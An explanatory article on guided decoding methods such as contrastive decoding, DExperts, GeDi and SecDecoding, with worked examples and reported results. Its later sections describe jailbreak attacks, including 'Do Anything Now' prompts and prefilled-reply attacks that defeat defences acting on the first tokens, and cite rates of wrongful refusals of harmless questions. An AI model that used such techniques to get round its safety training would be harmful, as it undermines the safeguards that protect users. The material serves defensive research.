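# Contrastive decoding and the use of small models to steer larger ones

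## How one model's predictions can be changed by another's

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers usually change its behaviour by changing its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Another family of methods runs one or two smaller models, called guide models, beside the large one, called the target model. At each step, these methods compare predictions and adjust the target's accordingly before the next piece of text is chosen. The target's weights stay the same, so it behaves exactly as it did before if the guides are removed.

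Changing one model's predictions with another's has several uses. Contrastive decoding, which dates from 2022, subtracts a weak model's predictions from a strong model's to produce better prose. Much the same arithmetic can keep toxic language out of a model's output, or give a large model the benefit of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that only a small model went through. It can also make a model behave as though it had never seen certain documents, which is one approach to unlearning. The model presumably still holds what it learned from those documents, though, because its weights are unchanged. All four uses rest on one formula, and much of what goes right or wrong with them can be seen in it.

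### From scores to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a toy vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, their total is 64.7, and the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because it cancels in the division.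 Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, and a gap of 1 makes the token with the higher logit e times as probable as the other.

A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is about −0.17 for A, −2.17 for B and −3.17 for C. Each is the token's logit minus 4.17, a constant shared by every token in the same context. Logits and log-probabilities are therefore interchangeable when adding and subtracting models' predictions.

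The model still has to choose one token, add it to the text and repeat the process. The rule for choosing is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Beam search keeps several partial continuations, extends each of them, and retains the ones with the highest total probability. It works well for translation, where the source sentence constrains the output, but badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while drawing tokens at random according to their full probabilities produced gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of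 tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together are drawn often enough to make the text incoherent.

Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities, and samples from them. With p = 0.9, the toy model would keep A and B and drop C.

### The formula

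Guidance comes in between the logits and the decoding method:

guided logits = target logits + λ × (logits of the guide to follow − logits of the guide to avoid)

The part in brackets is the contrast, worked out separately for each token in the current context. The number λ is the guidance strength, and at λ = 0 the target is back to normal. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, used this formula to control toxicity and sentiment. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same line for unlearning. (Both papers write the strength as α, a letter that contrastive decoding uses for something else.)

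Adding logits sounds like a crude thing to do to a probability model, but it has a clean interpretation, which Merchant and Levy derive in a few steps. Write P for the target's probability of a token, P⁺ for the probability from the guide to follow and P⁻ for the one from the guide to avoid. Each model's logit equals its log-probability plus a constant that does not depend on the token. Substitute that into the formula for all three models and gather the constants into a single C:

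log(guided probability) = log P + λ × (log P⁺ − log P⁻) + C

Undo the logarithms, and sums become products while differences become ratios:

guided probability ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^λ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the softmax does the final rescaling. The two guides together determine a multiplier for each token's probability under the target model. Where the guides agree, the multiplier is close to 1, so the target's probability barely changes before rescaling. The multiplier raises the probability of a token if the first guide rates it more likely than the second does, and lowers it if the first guide rates it less likely.

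This is a product of experts, a way of combining models by multiplying their probabilities that both papers trace to Geoffrey Hinton. In a product, a near-zero probability from any one model nearly rules out a token, whereas in an average a high probability from another model can make up for it. Liu and colleagues explain that a token ends up with high probability only if the target and the first guide both assign it a high probability and the second guide assigns it a low one.

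Dividing one guide's probability by the other's can cause problems when both are tiny. Suppose the target gives an implausible token a probability of 0.0001, while the guides give it 0.003 and 0.000003. All three probabilities are low, yet the ratio between the guides is 1,000, and at λ = 1 the token's weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 before rescaling. Ratios of tiny probabilities are mostly noise, and many tokens in a vocabulary have tiny probabilities. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the guides only to tokens in the target's own nucleus. Contrastive decoding has its own cut-off for the same purpose.

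### Three tokens, worked through

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the guide to follow scores all three equally, and the guide to avoid scores A well above B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target logits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Guide to follow, logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guide to avoid, logits | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided logits at λ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Guided logits at λ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
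| Probabilities with no guidance | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities at λ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Probabilities at λ = 2 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The product form gives the same answer. The guide to follow assigns each token a probability of one third, and the guide to avoid assigns about 0.79 to A and 0.11 to each of the other two. The ratios are therefore about 0.42 for A and 3.13 for the others. Multiplying the target's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives the row for λ = 1.

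The guide to follow is a poor language model here, since it has no preference among the tokens. The result is still sensible because the formula uses only the difference between the guides, so any fault they share cancels out. For example, if both guides were strongly biased towards B, with logits of 1, 6, 1 and 3, 6, 1, the contrast would still be −2, 0, 0, and the probabilities in the last two rows would not change.

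B is about 2.7 times as likely as C in every row, because the guides do not differ in their predictions for either one. A loses probability, and the others gain it in proportion to what they already had. The target's relative probabilities for the alternatives to A are therefore unchanged, which is much of the method's appeal.

How visibly λ changes the text depends on the decoding method. In this example, greedy decoding still picks A for any λ below 1, so the text does not change. At exactly 1, A and B tie, and just above 1, greedy decoding always picks B. With sampling, B gradually becomes more likely relative to A as λ increases.

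Guidance can also go too far. Suppose the ideal model that the guidance is meant to imitate would give A a probability of 0.42. At λ = 1 the guided model matches this, but at λ = 2 it overshoots and gives A only 0.09. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to keep slurs out of a chatbot may be happy to overshoot, as long as the text stays fluent. Overshooting does matter in a case Merchant and Levy describe, where a model is supposed to forget a financial crisis so that an analyst can test a trading strategy as of an earlier date. If the reasonable forecast at the time was a 20% chance of recession, a model pushed too hard will give a lower chance, which spoils the test.

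### Which model goes where

The uses differ mainly in which models fill the slots.

| Use | Target model | Guide to follow | Guide to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity control | Large pretrained model | Small model fine-tuned on non-toxic text (the "expert") | Small model fine-tuned on toxic text (the "anti-expert") |
| Contrastive decoding | Large model (here the "expert") | None | Small, weaker model (the "amateur") |
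| Transfer of fine-tuning | Large model without the fine-tuning | Small model after fine-tuning | The same small model before fine-tuning |
| Unlearning with two guides | Large model that has seen the unwanted data | Small model trained without that data | Small model trained with it |

"Expert" means a small guide model in toxicity control but the large model itself in contrastive decoding. Unlike the other methods, contrastive decoding has no guide to follow. It subtracts the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's, which is the formula with λ = 1 and without the term for that guide. The toxicity and fine-tuning methods are more closely related, and Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) list them with identical formulas in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to generate text.

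The slots in the table are also less rigid than they look. At λ = 1 the formula adds two models' outputs and subtracts a third's, so either of the two added models can be treated as the target. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), the source of the fine-tuning row, uses this symmetry. Its method can be seen equally as adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large model or as adding the large model's broader pretraining to a small fine-tuned model.

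### Why small guides can work

Small guides are useful partly because they take much less compute to train than large models. Training a frontier model takes millions of GPU-hours, by Merchant and Levy's account, so developers won't retrain one each time a publisher asks them to remove a book. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of fine-tuning a guide on one GPU were enough to reduce toxicity to about the level of the strongest earlier method they compared against.

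Guiding a target model also doesn't require access to its weights. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which showed them only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. But guidance still requires some access to the target's scores, which Welleck and colleagues note that commercial providers increasingly withhold.

None of this explains why a small model's predictions should be any use to a large one. The argument starts from an identity that *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) spells out for fine-tuning:

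tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits − base logits)

This is trivially true, but computing the bracketed difference requires already having the tuned model. The method instead uses the same difference between two small models, which is its only approximation. It works only if that difference resembles the one wanted in the large model, token by token, in the contexts that matter. The small models do not have to be good, or even close to the large one.

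There is evidence that it often does, well enough to be useful. The same paper reports guiding Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, with a tuned and an untuned version of OLMo2-1B, a model about an eighth of its size from a different developer. A byte-level technique got around the models' different vocabularies. The combination consistently beat both the unguided Llama model and the small tuned model on its own. Still, the small pair's difference only approximates the wanted one. If it matched exactly, λ = 1 would always be the right setting, but Merchant and Levy got their best results at about 0.8 on one set of question-answering tests and at 1.5 on another. Users therefore have to search for the strength that suits the task.

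The resemblance can fail because the guides differ in more than the intended respect. If one guide has read toxic internet comments and the other has read encyclopedias, the contrast will reflect every difference between comments and encyclopedia entries, including toxicity. This is why Liu and colleagues trained both of their guides on comments. When they replaced the non-toxic guide with the target itself, toxicity still fell, but the text became less fluent and less varied, probably because the contrast included more differences unrelated to toxicity. Merchant and Levy faced a similar problem. In one of their benchmarks, the data to keep was about nine times as large as the data to forget, so guides trained separately on the two sets would have differed partly in how much training they had received. They therefore trained one guide on both sets and the other only on the data to keep, which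 left the unwanted data as the main difference.

It can also fail when the target has learned a fact that both guides are too small to have learned. The guides then assign the same probabilities to the relevant tokens, so the contrast is zero and increasing λ has no effect. Merchant and Levy tested even simpler guides by replacing their neural guides with trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two. These did surprisingly well when the questions closely followed the wording of the training text, but failed almost entirely on the benchmark with longer and more complex questions.

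## Steering away from toxic and harmful text with experts and anti-experts

Researchers were subtracting one model's predictions from another's before today's large language models existed. Chatbots in the mid-2010s answered almost everything with "I don't know" or something equally safe. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that four stock phrases made up 32% of the replies from a model trained on film subtitles. Phrases like these win because they are fairly probable after any message at all. Li and colleagues therefore ranked replies by a different score, in which S is the message and T is the reply:

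score = log P(T | S) − λ × log P(T)

The second term is the reply's log-probability according to a model that has not seen the message. At λ = 1, the score measures how much more probable the message makes the reply, which is called mutual information. Suppose the reply "I don't know" has a probability of 0.02 after "How old are you?" and 0.015 in general, while "Twenty-eight" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 in general. The question makes "I don't know" a third more likely and "Twenty-eight" a hundred times more likely, so "Twenty-eight" scores higher. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the subtraction also works token by token, which gives the guidance formula with only a guide to avoid.

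A model of ordinary replies gives high probability to good grammar as well as to clichés, so subtracting it penalises both. In theory a λ below 1 should prevent this, but in practice the system still produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the model only over the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence, because the bad grammar tended to appear later. On the film dialogue, the share of distinct words in the output more than tripled, and the replies overlapped more with the real scripts. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the guided model answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

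### GeDi: a small model as a classifier

Subtraction specifies only what to avoid, but Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, also specified what kind of text to aim for. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on labelled text, putting a code for the label at the start of each example. This one small model could then make two sets of predictions, for example one when its input began with the code for toxic text and another when it began with the code for non-toxic text.

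To guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, GeDi runs the small model twice at each step, once with each code. Bayes' rule then turns the two predictions into the probability that the text, with a given token added, belongs to the wanted class:

P(wanted) = A × P⁺ / (A × P⁺ + B × P⁻)

P⁺ and P⁻ are the token's probabilities under the wanted and unwanted codes, and A and B are the probabilities of the text so far under the same two codes. This version assumes the classes are equally common and leaves out an adjustment for length. GeDi raises the result to a power, multiplies it by the target's probability for the token, and rescales. It also discards some of the tokens that do worst on the classification.

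GeDi needs only two runs per step to classify every possible next token, whereas an ordinary classifier would need tens of thousands because it has to process each token separately. Generation with GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the target model's internal activations.

One of Krause and colleagues' experiments shows why two guides from the same domain are better than one. They trained a small model on film reviews labelled by sentiment, then used it to continue the openings of books. When the small model wrote positive text alone, human raters thought 55% to 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When it guided GPT-2 XL instead, the figure was 2%, and the text was still more positive than GPT-2 XL's own. Words such as "cinematic" are likely in both good and bad reviews, so they cancel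 out. The cancellation was less complete when GPT-2 XL was guided towards negative text, and 7% to 16% of the results still resembled reviews.

Raters scored the toxicity of 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average fell from 1.45 for GPT-2 XL to 1.17 with GeDi, and the rated quality of the writing rose slightly.

### DExperts: two guides and no classifier

Liu and colleagues dropped the classification step. DExperts applies the guidance formula directly, multiplying the target's probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^λ.

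The change matters because GeDi's multiplier can never exceed 1 and depends on all the preceding text. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.08 under the toxic one. If the preceding text is equally likely under both codes, adding this token gives a 0.2 chance that the text is non-toxic, compared with 0.5 for a neutral token. If the preceding text is 99 times as likely under the non-toxic code, the chance is 0.96 with this token and 0.99 with a neutral one, so the suspect token is barely at a disadvantage before GeDi applies its exponent. DExperts uses the ratio of the two token probabilities, 0.25, in both cases. Liu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that combining the predictions directly steers more effectively than turning them into a classification first.

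At each step, DExperts first restricts the candidate tokens to the target model's nucleus, with p = 0.9, then applies the guidance and samples without further truncation. Because the truncation comes first, even strong guidance cannot bring back a token outside the nucleus. This also means that if every continuation in the nucleus is offensive, the guidance can only shift probability among offensive continuations.

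The main experiments steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Liu and colleagues made the expert and anti-expert by fine-tuning GPT-2 models of three sizes, the smallest with 124 million parameters, on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. They set λ, the steering strength, to 2 after comparing toxicity and fluency at several values.

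The test used a sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens generated for each. Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, scored the continuations. The main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. The measure of fluency was perplexity, which rises as a reference model (here the larger GPT-2 XL) assigns the text lower probability.

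| Method | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert writing by itself | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 32.41 |

The second row is the most informative, I'd argue, for anyone wondering where the benefit comes from.

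The expert was trained only on clean comments, yet by itself it was nearly as toxic as GPT-2 Large. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from subtracting the anti-expert. Subtracting it without adding an expert lowered the toxicity figure to 0.191 but doubled perplexity, probably because nothing cancelled out what the anti-expert had learned about online comments in general.

The expert also helps because moving away from one kind of text does not reliably lead to its opposite. In a side experiment on sentiment, Liu and colleagues chose prompts that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively and steered the model towards positive text. With both a positive expert and a negative anti-expert, 36% of continuations were positive, compared with 4% with the anti-expert alone.

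Guide size made little difference to toxicity. Small guides did slightly better than large ones, but the text was somewhat less fluent. Generating each continuation took 0.186 seconds with small guides, 0.334 with large guides, and 0.094 with none. GeDi took 0.276 seconds. GeDi's high perplexity may be partly due to its recommended settings, which penalize repeated words.

The amount of training data mattered slightly more than the size of the guide models. About 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the full set, were enough to match GeDi, and more data brought further gains. On GPT-3 Ada, Liu and colleagues could adjust only the 100 tokens visible through OpenAI's interface, but the probability of toxic output still fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

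Human raters saw a smaller difference. In paired comparisons on 120 prompts, they chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose GPT-2 Large, and judged the two about equally fluent. The automated measure, which fell from 0.520 to 0.128, is based on the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, those figures would mean that about 3% and 0.5% of single continuations were toxic, so most pairs would contain nothing toxic to compare.

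### What the toxicity scores miss

Jigsaw, the Google unit that develops Perspective API, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition leaves out a lot, including politely expressed stereotypes. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a benchmark around toxic language that earlier tests had missed, and found serious gaps in several categories even after a major update to Perspective API.

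The scorer also rates some harmless text as toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested PPLM and two kinds of filtering on the same collection of prompts. Human raters broadly agreed with the automated scores about which methods helped, but they often disagreed with the high scores that remained after strong detoxification. Continuations of 20 tokens can be too short to judge, and a harmless word cut off after its first few letters can look like an insult.

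Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to text that mentions minority groups and to text in African-American English. Welbl and colleagues' more worrying finding was that models detoxified with such scores became worse at predicting text about and by marginalised groups, including friendly text. They did not test DExperts, but its guides also learned from labelled online comments, so it could easily have the same problem. The perplexity figures above would not show this, because they measure how fluent the guided model's text is, not the range of things it has stopped writing.

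The evaluation is also somewhat circular. Perspective API and the expert and anti-expert models were all trained on annotated online comments, so DExperts may do especially well on the kind of toxicity that Perspective API detects. The human comparison is therefore important evidence, even though it is small. It will soon be impossible to repeat the original test, because Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

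### SecDecoding: guidance that depends on the request

With chat models, the concern has moved from offensive wording to harmful requests. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training. Retraining the model against each new attack is expensive, and *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026) points out that the retraining does not transfer easily to other model families. Steering the model with a pair of small models could be cheaper, provided that it doesn't change the responses to ordinary requests.

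In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a pair from a small chat model and a safety-tuned copy of it. For the Qwen2 family, the small model had 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned the copy on only 36 harmful prompts with refusals and 18 harmless prompts with the small model's own answers. They used those answers so that the two models would keep giving similar predictions on ordinary requests.

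The contrast is the tuned guide's logits minus the untuned guide's, as in DExperts. The new part is that λ changes at every token:

λ = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the reply, and d is the sum of the absolute differences between the two guides' probabilities for a fixed list of tokens. The list contains tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a few that signal agreement, such as "sure". The sum leaves out any token to which both guides give a very low probability. At the first token, a d of 0.01 gives a λ of about 1, and a d of 0.1 gives about 6.3. If d is zero, λ is also zero and the target generates text as usual. The last factor weakens the guidance as the reply goes on, and by the fiftieth token λ cannot exceed 0.9.

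Concentrating on the opening makes sense because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried 100 jailbreak prompts on Qwen2-7B and found that making its replies begin with "I'm" cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 85% to 19%. They also found that safety tuning raised the probability of refusal words even when the tuned model went on to comply. This helps explain how a weak guide can be useful, since the contrast can favor refusal even when the guide's own text doesn't refuse.

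The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The middle columns are averages over seven kinds of jailbreak, and the last column covers "Do Anything Now" prompts, a separate set collected from public use. SafeDecoding is a 2024 method that safety-tunes a copy of the large target model itself and uses that copy to adjust the first few tokens.

| Target | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | SecDecoding, "Do Anything Now" |
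|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% | 28% |
| Qwen2-72B, safety training removed | 88% | 79% | 8% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety training removed | 63% | 3% | 3% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B, safety training removed | 90% | 71% | 12% | 44% |

These reductions are large, especially for the 70-billion-parameter models, given how small their guides are. But three of the four targets were versions without safety training, which left far more room for improvement. On the standard Qwen2-72B chat model, attacks succeeded only 9% of the time without SecDecoding and 2% with it. The comparison with SafeDecoding is also slightly unfair, because Wang, Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune SafeDecoding's settings extensively.

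A bigger problem is how they counted successful attacks. They generated only 32 tokens per reply and counted any reply without a refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", as a successful attack, even if it was harmless confusion. A reply that apologised and then complied would have counted as safe. SecDecoding uses many of the same words to set how strongly it steers, so the test probably overstates its effectiveness. Having a human or a capable model read full replies would better measure how much harm the method prevents.

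The guidance had little effect on ordinary use of Qwen2-7B. The model's score went from 64.0 to 64.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 57.5 to 56.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The Llama models' MMLU scores also barely changed, but their TruthfulQA scores fell further, from 51.9 to 43.2 for the smaller model and from 66.2 to 54.4 for the larger. The guidance evidently still affects answers to some harmless questions.

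On its own, SecDecoding slows generation on Qwen2-72B from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second. Wang, Liu and colleagues raised the speed to 5.6 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a small model, here the safety-tuned guide, drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. An undefended model could also use speculative decoding, so this result shows only that the two techniques combine well.

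The paper also reports success on GPT-3.5, but these results are hard to treat as separate evidence. The undefended results match those for Qwen2-7B exactly on all five attacks, as do several of the defended ones.

### Guiding with a single safe model

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tried using only one guide. They safety-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and moved Llama 2 13B's probabilities towards TinyLlama's. Strong guidance badly hurt the large model's performance in mathematics, while weak guidance did not make it safe enough. They attributed this to the difference in ability between the two models. Adding an untuned copy of TinyLlama would presumably have cancelled out much of that difference, as the second guide does in SecDecoding.

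Their solution was to vary the method with the request. The small model drafts tokens, and the system tracks how many the large model accepts. This agreement is usually high on harmless requests and low on harmful ones. When it is high, the system chooses mainly among tokens that both models rank near the top, but falls back on the large model's choices if that set omits the large model's top tokens. When agreement is low, the system admits the top tokens of either model, so it can choose a refusal even if the large model gives it a low probability.

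The main test was an attack in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply, which defeats defences that act only on the first few tokens. With 20 tokens supplied, attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded 32% of the time without a defence, 31% with SafeDecoding and 5% with the new method. Another language model judged the replies, which is a better test than searching for keywords. On Llama 2 7B, the new method raised wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive questions only from 20.0% to 20.8%, while SafeDecoding raised them to 28.4%. The new method also lowered the 13B model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 32.3 to 26.5.

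Other defences use one model and create the contrast by changing its input. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's logits with and without a safety prompt. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists two more that use reversed or opposite prompts. SafeCoDe, from *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), applies the approach to images by contrasting a model's predictions for a real image with those for a noisy version of it. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) presents SafeInfer, which both guides the target model's output and changes its internal activations.

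The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training. Liu and colleagues warned in their original paper that methods for controlling toxicity can be misused.

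## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a small model's habits from a large model

DExperts needs an anti-expert trained on examples of the unwanted text, and it is much less clear what those examples would be for dull or rambling prose than for toxic comments. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, avoided the problem by subtracting an ordinary small language model, which they took off the shelf and did not train any further. (The lead author is Xiang Lisa Li, not the Li of the 2015 chatbot paper.)

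### Repetition and drift

In 2022, the most probable text from a language model was repetitive, and randomly sampled text wandered off topic. Holtzman and colleagues had measured the repetition in 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2 Large. With greedy decoding, 74% of passages ended in a phrase occurring at least three times in a row, compared with 29% for beam search and 0.3% for human text. Each repetition of a phrase also makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

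Searching harder for probable text doesn't help, because the model assigns loops a higher probability than good writing. Under GPT-2 Large, human passages had a perplexity of 12.4, compared with 1.5 for beam search and 22.7 for unrestricted sampling. Human writing is less predictable than the model's most probable text but more predictable than its random draws. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that this unpredictability is a feature of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious, and doubted that larger models alone would fix the problem. Li and colleagues later found that with greedy decoding, 71% of four-token sequences in GPT-2 XL's output were repeats, and the figure was still 40% for GPT-3 Davinci, a far larger model.

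Nucleus sampling prevents most loops, but it still picks tokens at random, and one odd choice can change the topic for the rest of a passage. Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the start of an encyclopedia entry on a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game. With nucleus sampling, the text turned into an email within a few sentences and then into a message to a singer. With contrastive decoding, it remained an encyclopedia entry about the game, though it wrongly described the 1991 game as the successor to one from 1994.

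### The method, step by step

Small models usually have these faults to a greater degree. When a large and a small model both rate a repetitive token as the most probable, the large one often leaves more probability for good alternatives. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the text mentions Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model puts much of its probability on repeating those words. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but "1961" stands out once the small model's predictions are subtracted.

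The large model is the expert and the small one is the amateur. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. Both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The method keeps only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least α times that of the expert's top token. Li and colleagues set α, the plausibility threshold, to 0.1 throughout.
3. Each remaining token gets a score, which is its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the amateur.
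4. Beam search extends the five partial continuations with the highest total scores.

The threshold in step 2 rises with the probability of the expert's top token. If that probability is 0.05, any token above 0.005 stays in, which could leave well over a hundred candidates. If it is above about 0.91, no other token can qualify, because the combined probability of all the others is less than a tenth of the top token's.

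Li and colleagues give two cases that show why the method needs this rule. In the Honolulu example, the expert assigns the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the amateur assigns it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is nearly 40,000, a difference of about 10.6 in log-probabilities. No other token has a higher contrast, so without the rule "NetMessage" would be the next word.

In the opposite case, a correct token has almost no contrast. The models split "unicorn" into two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006. Any token with a probability of one in a million under the expert and one in two million under the amateur would score higher, at 0.69. The plausibility rule prevents this by leaving "orn" as the only candidate.

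The subtraction is still quite aggressive among the tokens that survive. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 under both models, while another has 0.06 under the expert and 0.03 under the amateur. Their scores are 0 and 0.69, so the method prefers the second token, although the expert considers it eight times less likely. A gentler form, set out in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), retains more of the expert's own ranking:

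guided logits = expert logits + λ × (expert logits − amateur logits)

This is the general guidance formula with the expert as both the target and the guide to follow. In the example, the less likely token would now score highest only if λ were above about 3. The plausibility threshold works as before. With α = 0.1, it discards every token whose logit is more than 2.3 below the top one.

### Choosing the amateur

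Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur. They paired GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small, and OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, with the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M. Models from one family normally share a vocabulary, which makes the subtraction straightforward.

Li and colleagues also adjusted the amateur's temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, so the amateur's most probable tokens are penalised more. They used 0.5 for the GPT-2 amateur and 1.0 for the OPT amateur. Halving the temperature doubles every gap between the amateur's logits, which ranks the tokens at a given step just as subtracting the amateur twice would. The GPT-2 experiments therefore used an effective guidance strength of 2. At very high temperatures, the amateur gives every token nearly the same probability,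 so the subtraction has little effect and the loops return.

The last adjustment was to give the amateur only the prompt's final token and the text generated so far. The expert received the full prompt and the same generated text, so the contrast also favoured tokens that the full prompt made more likely. This is close to the mutual-information score from the 2015 chatbot work.

### What the experiments found

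The tests used news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories. Each prompt was the first 32 words of a real text, and the models continued it for 256 tokens. Three automatic measures compared the results:

- Diversity is the share of two-token sequences in a passage that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three-token and four-token sequences. A passage with no repeated sequences scores 1.
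- Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation, which a separate model produces.
- MAUVE compares a whole collection of machine text with a collection of human text.

In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed the last measure to catch both text that people wouldn't write and a failure to cover the range of text they would. It sorts both collections into clusters of similar passages, then compares how much of each collection falls into each cluster. To do this, it mixes the two distributions in a series of proportions and measures how far each distribution is from each mixture. The score lies between 0 and 1, and only identical distributions score 1.

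| Expert and type of text | MAUVE, nucleus | MAUVE, contrastive | Coherence, nucleus | Coherence, contrastive | Diversity, nucleus | Diversity, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, news | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| OPT-13B, news | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
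| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| OPT-13B, stories | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

(For OPT-13B on Wikipedia, the paper's appendix gives nucleus sampling 0.86, 0.58 and 0.89 instead, probably because the main table swapped two rows. Contrastive decoding is ahead on MAUVE and coherence either way.)

The gains in MAUVE are small and the gains in coherence look large, but high coherence scores can be misleading. Greedy decoding with GPT-2 XL scored 0.65 on news, higher than nucleus sampling, because a passage that keeps repeating one sentence stays on topic. *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied the same measure to the original human-written texts, which scored only 0.65 on news, 0.63 on Wikipedia and 0.51 on stories. Contrastive decoding exceeds all three scores, so its passages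 may stick to their prompts more closely than human writing does.

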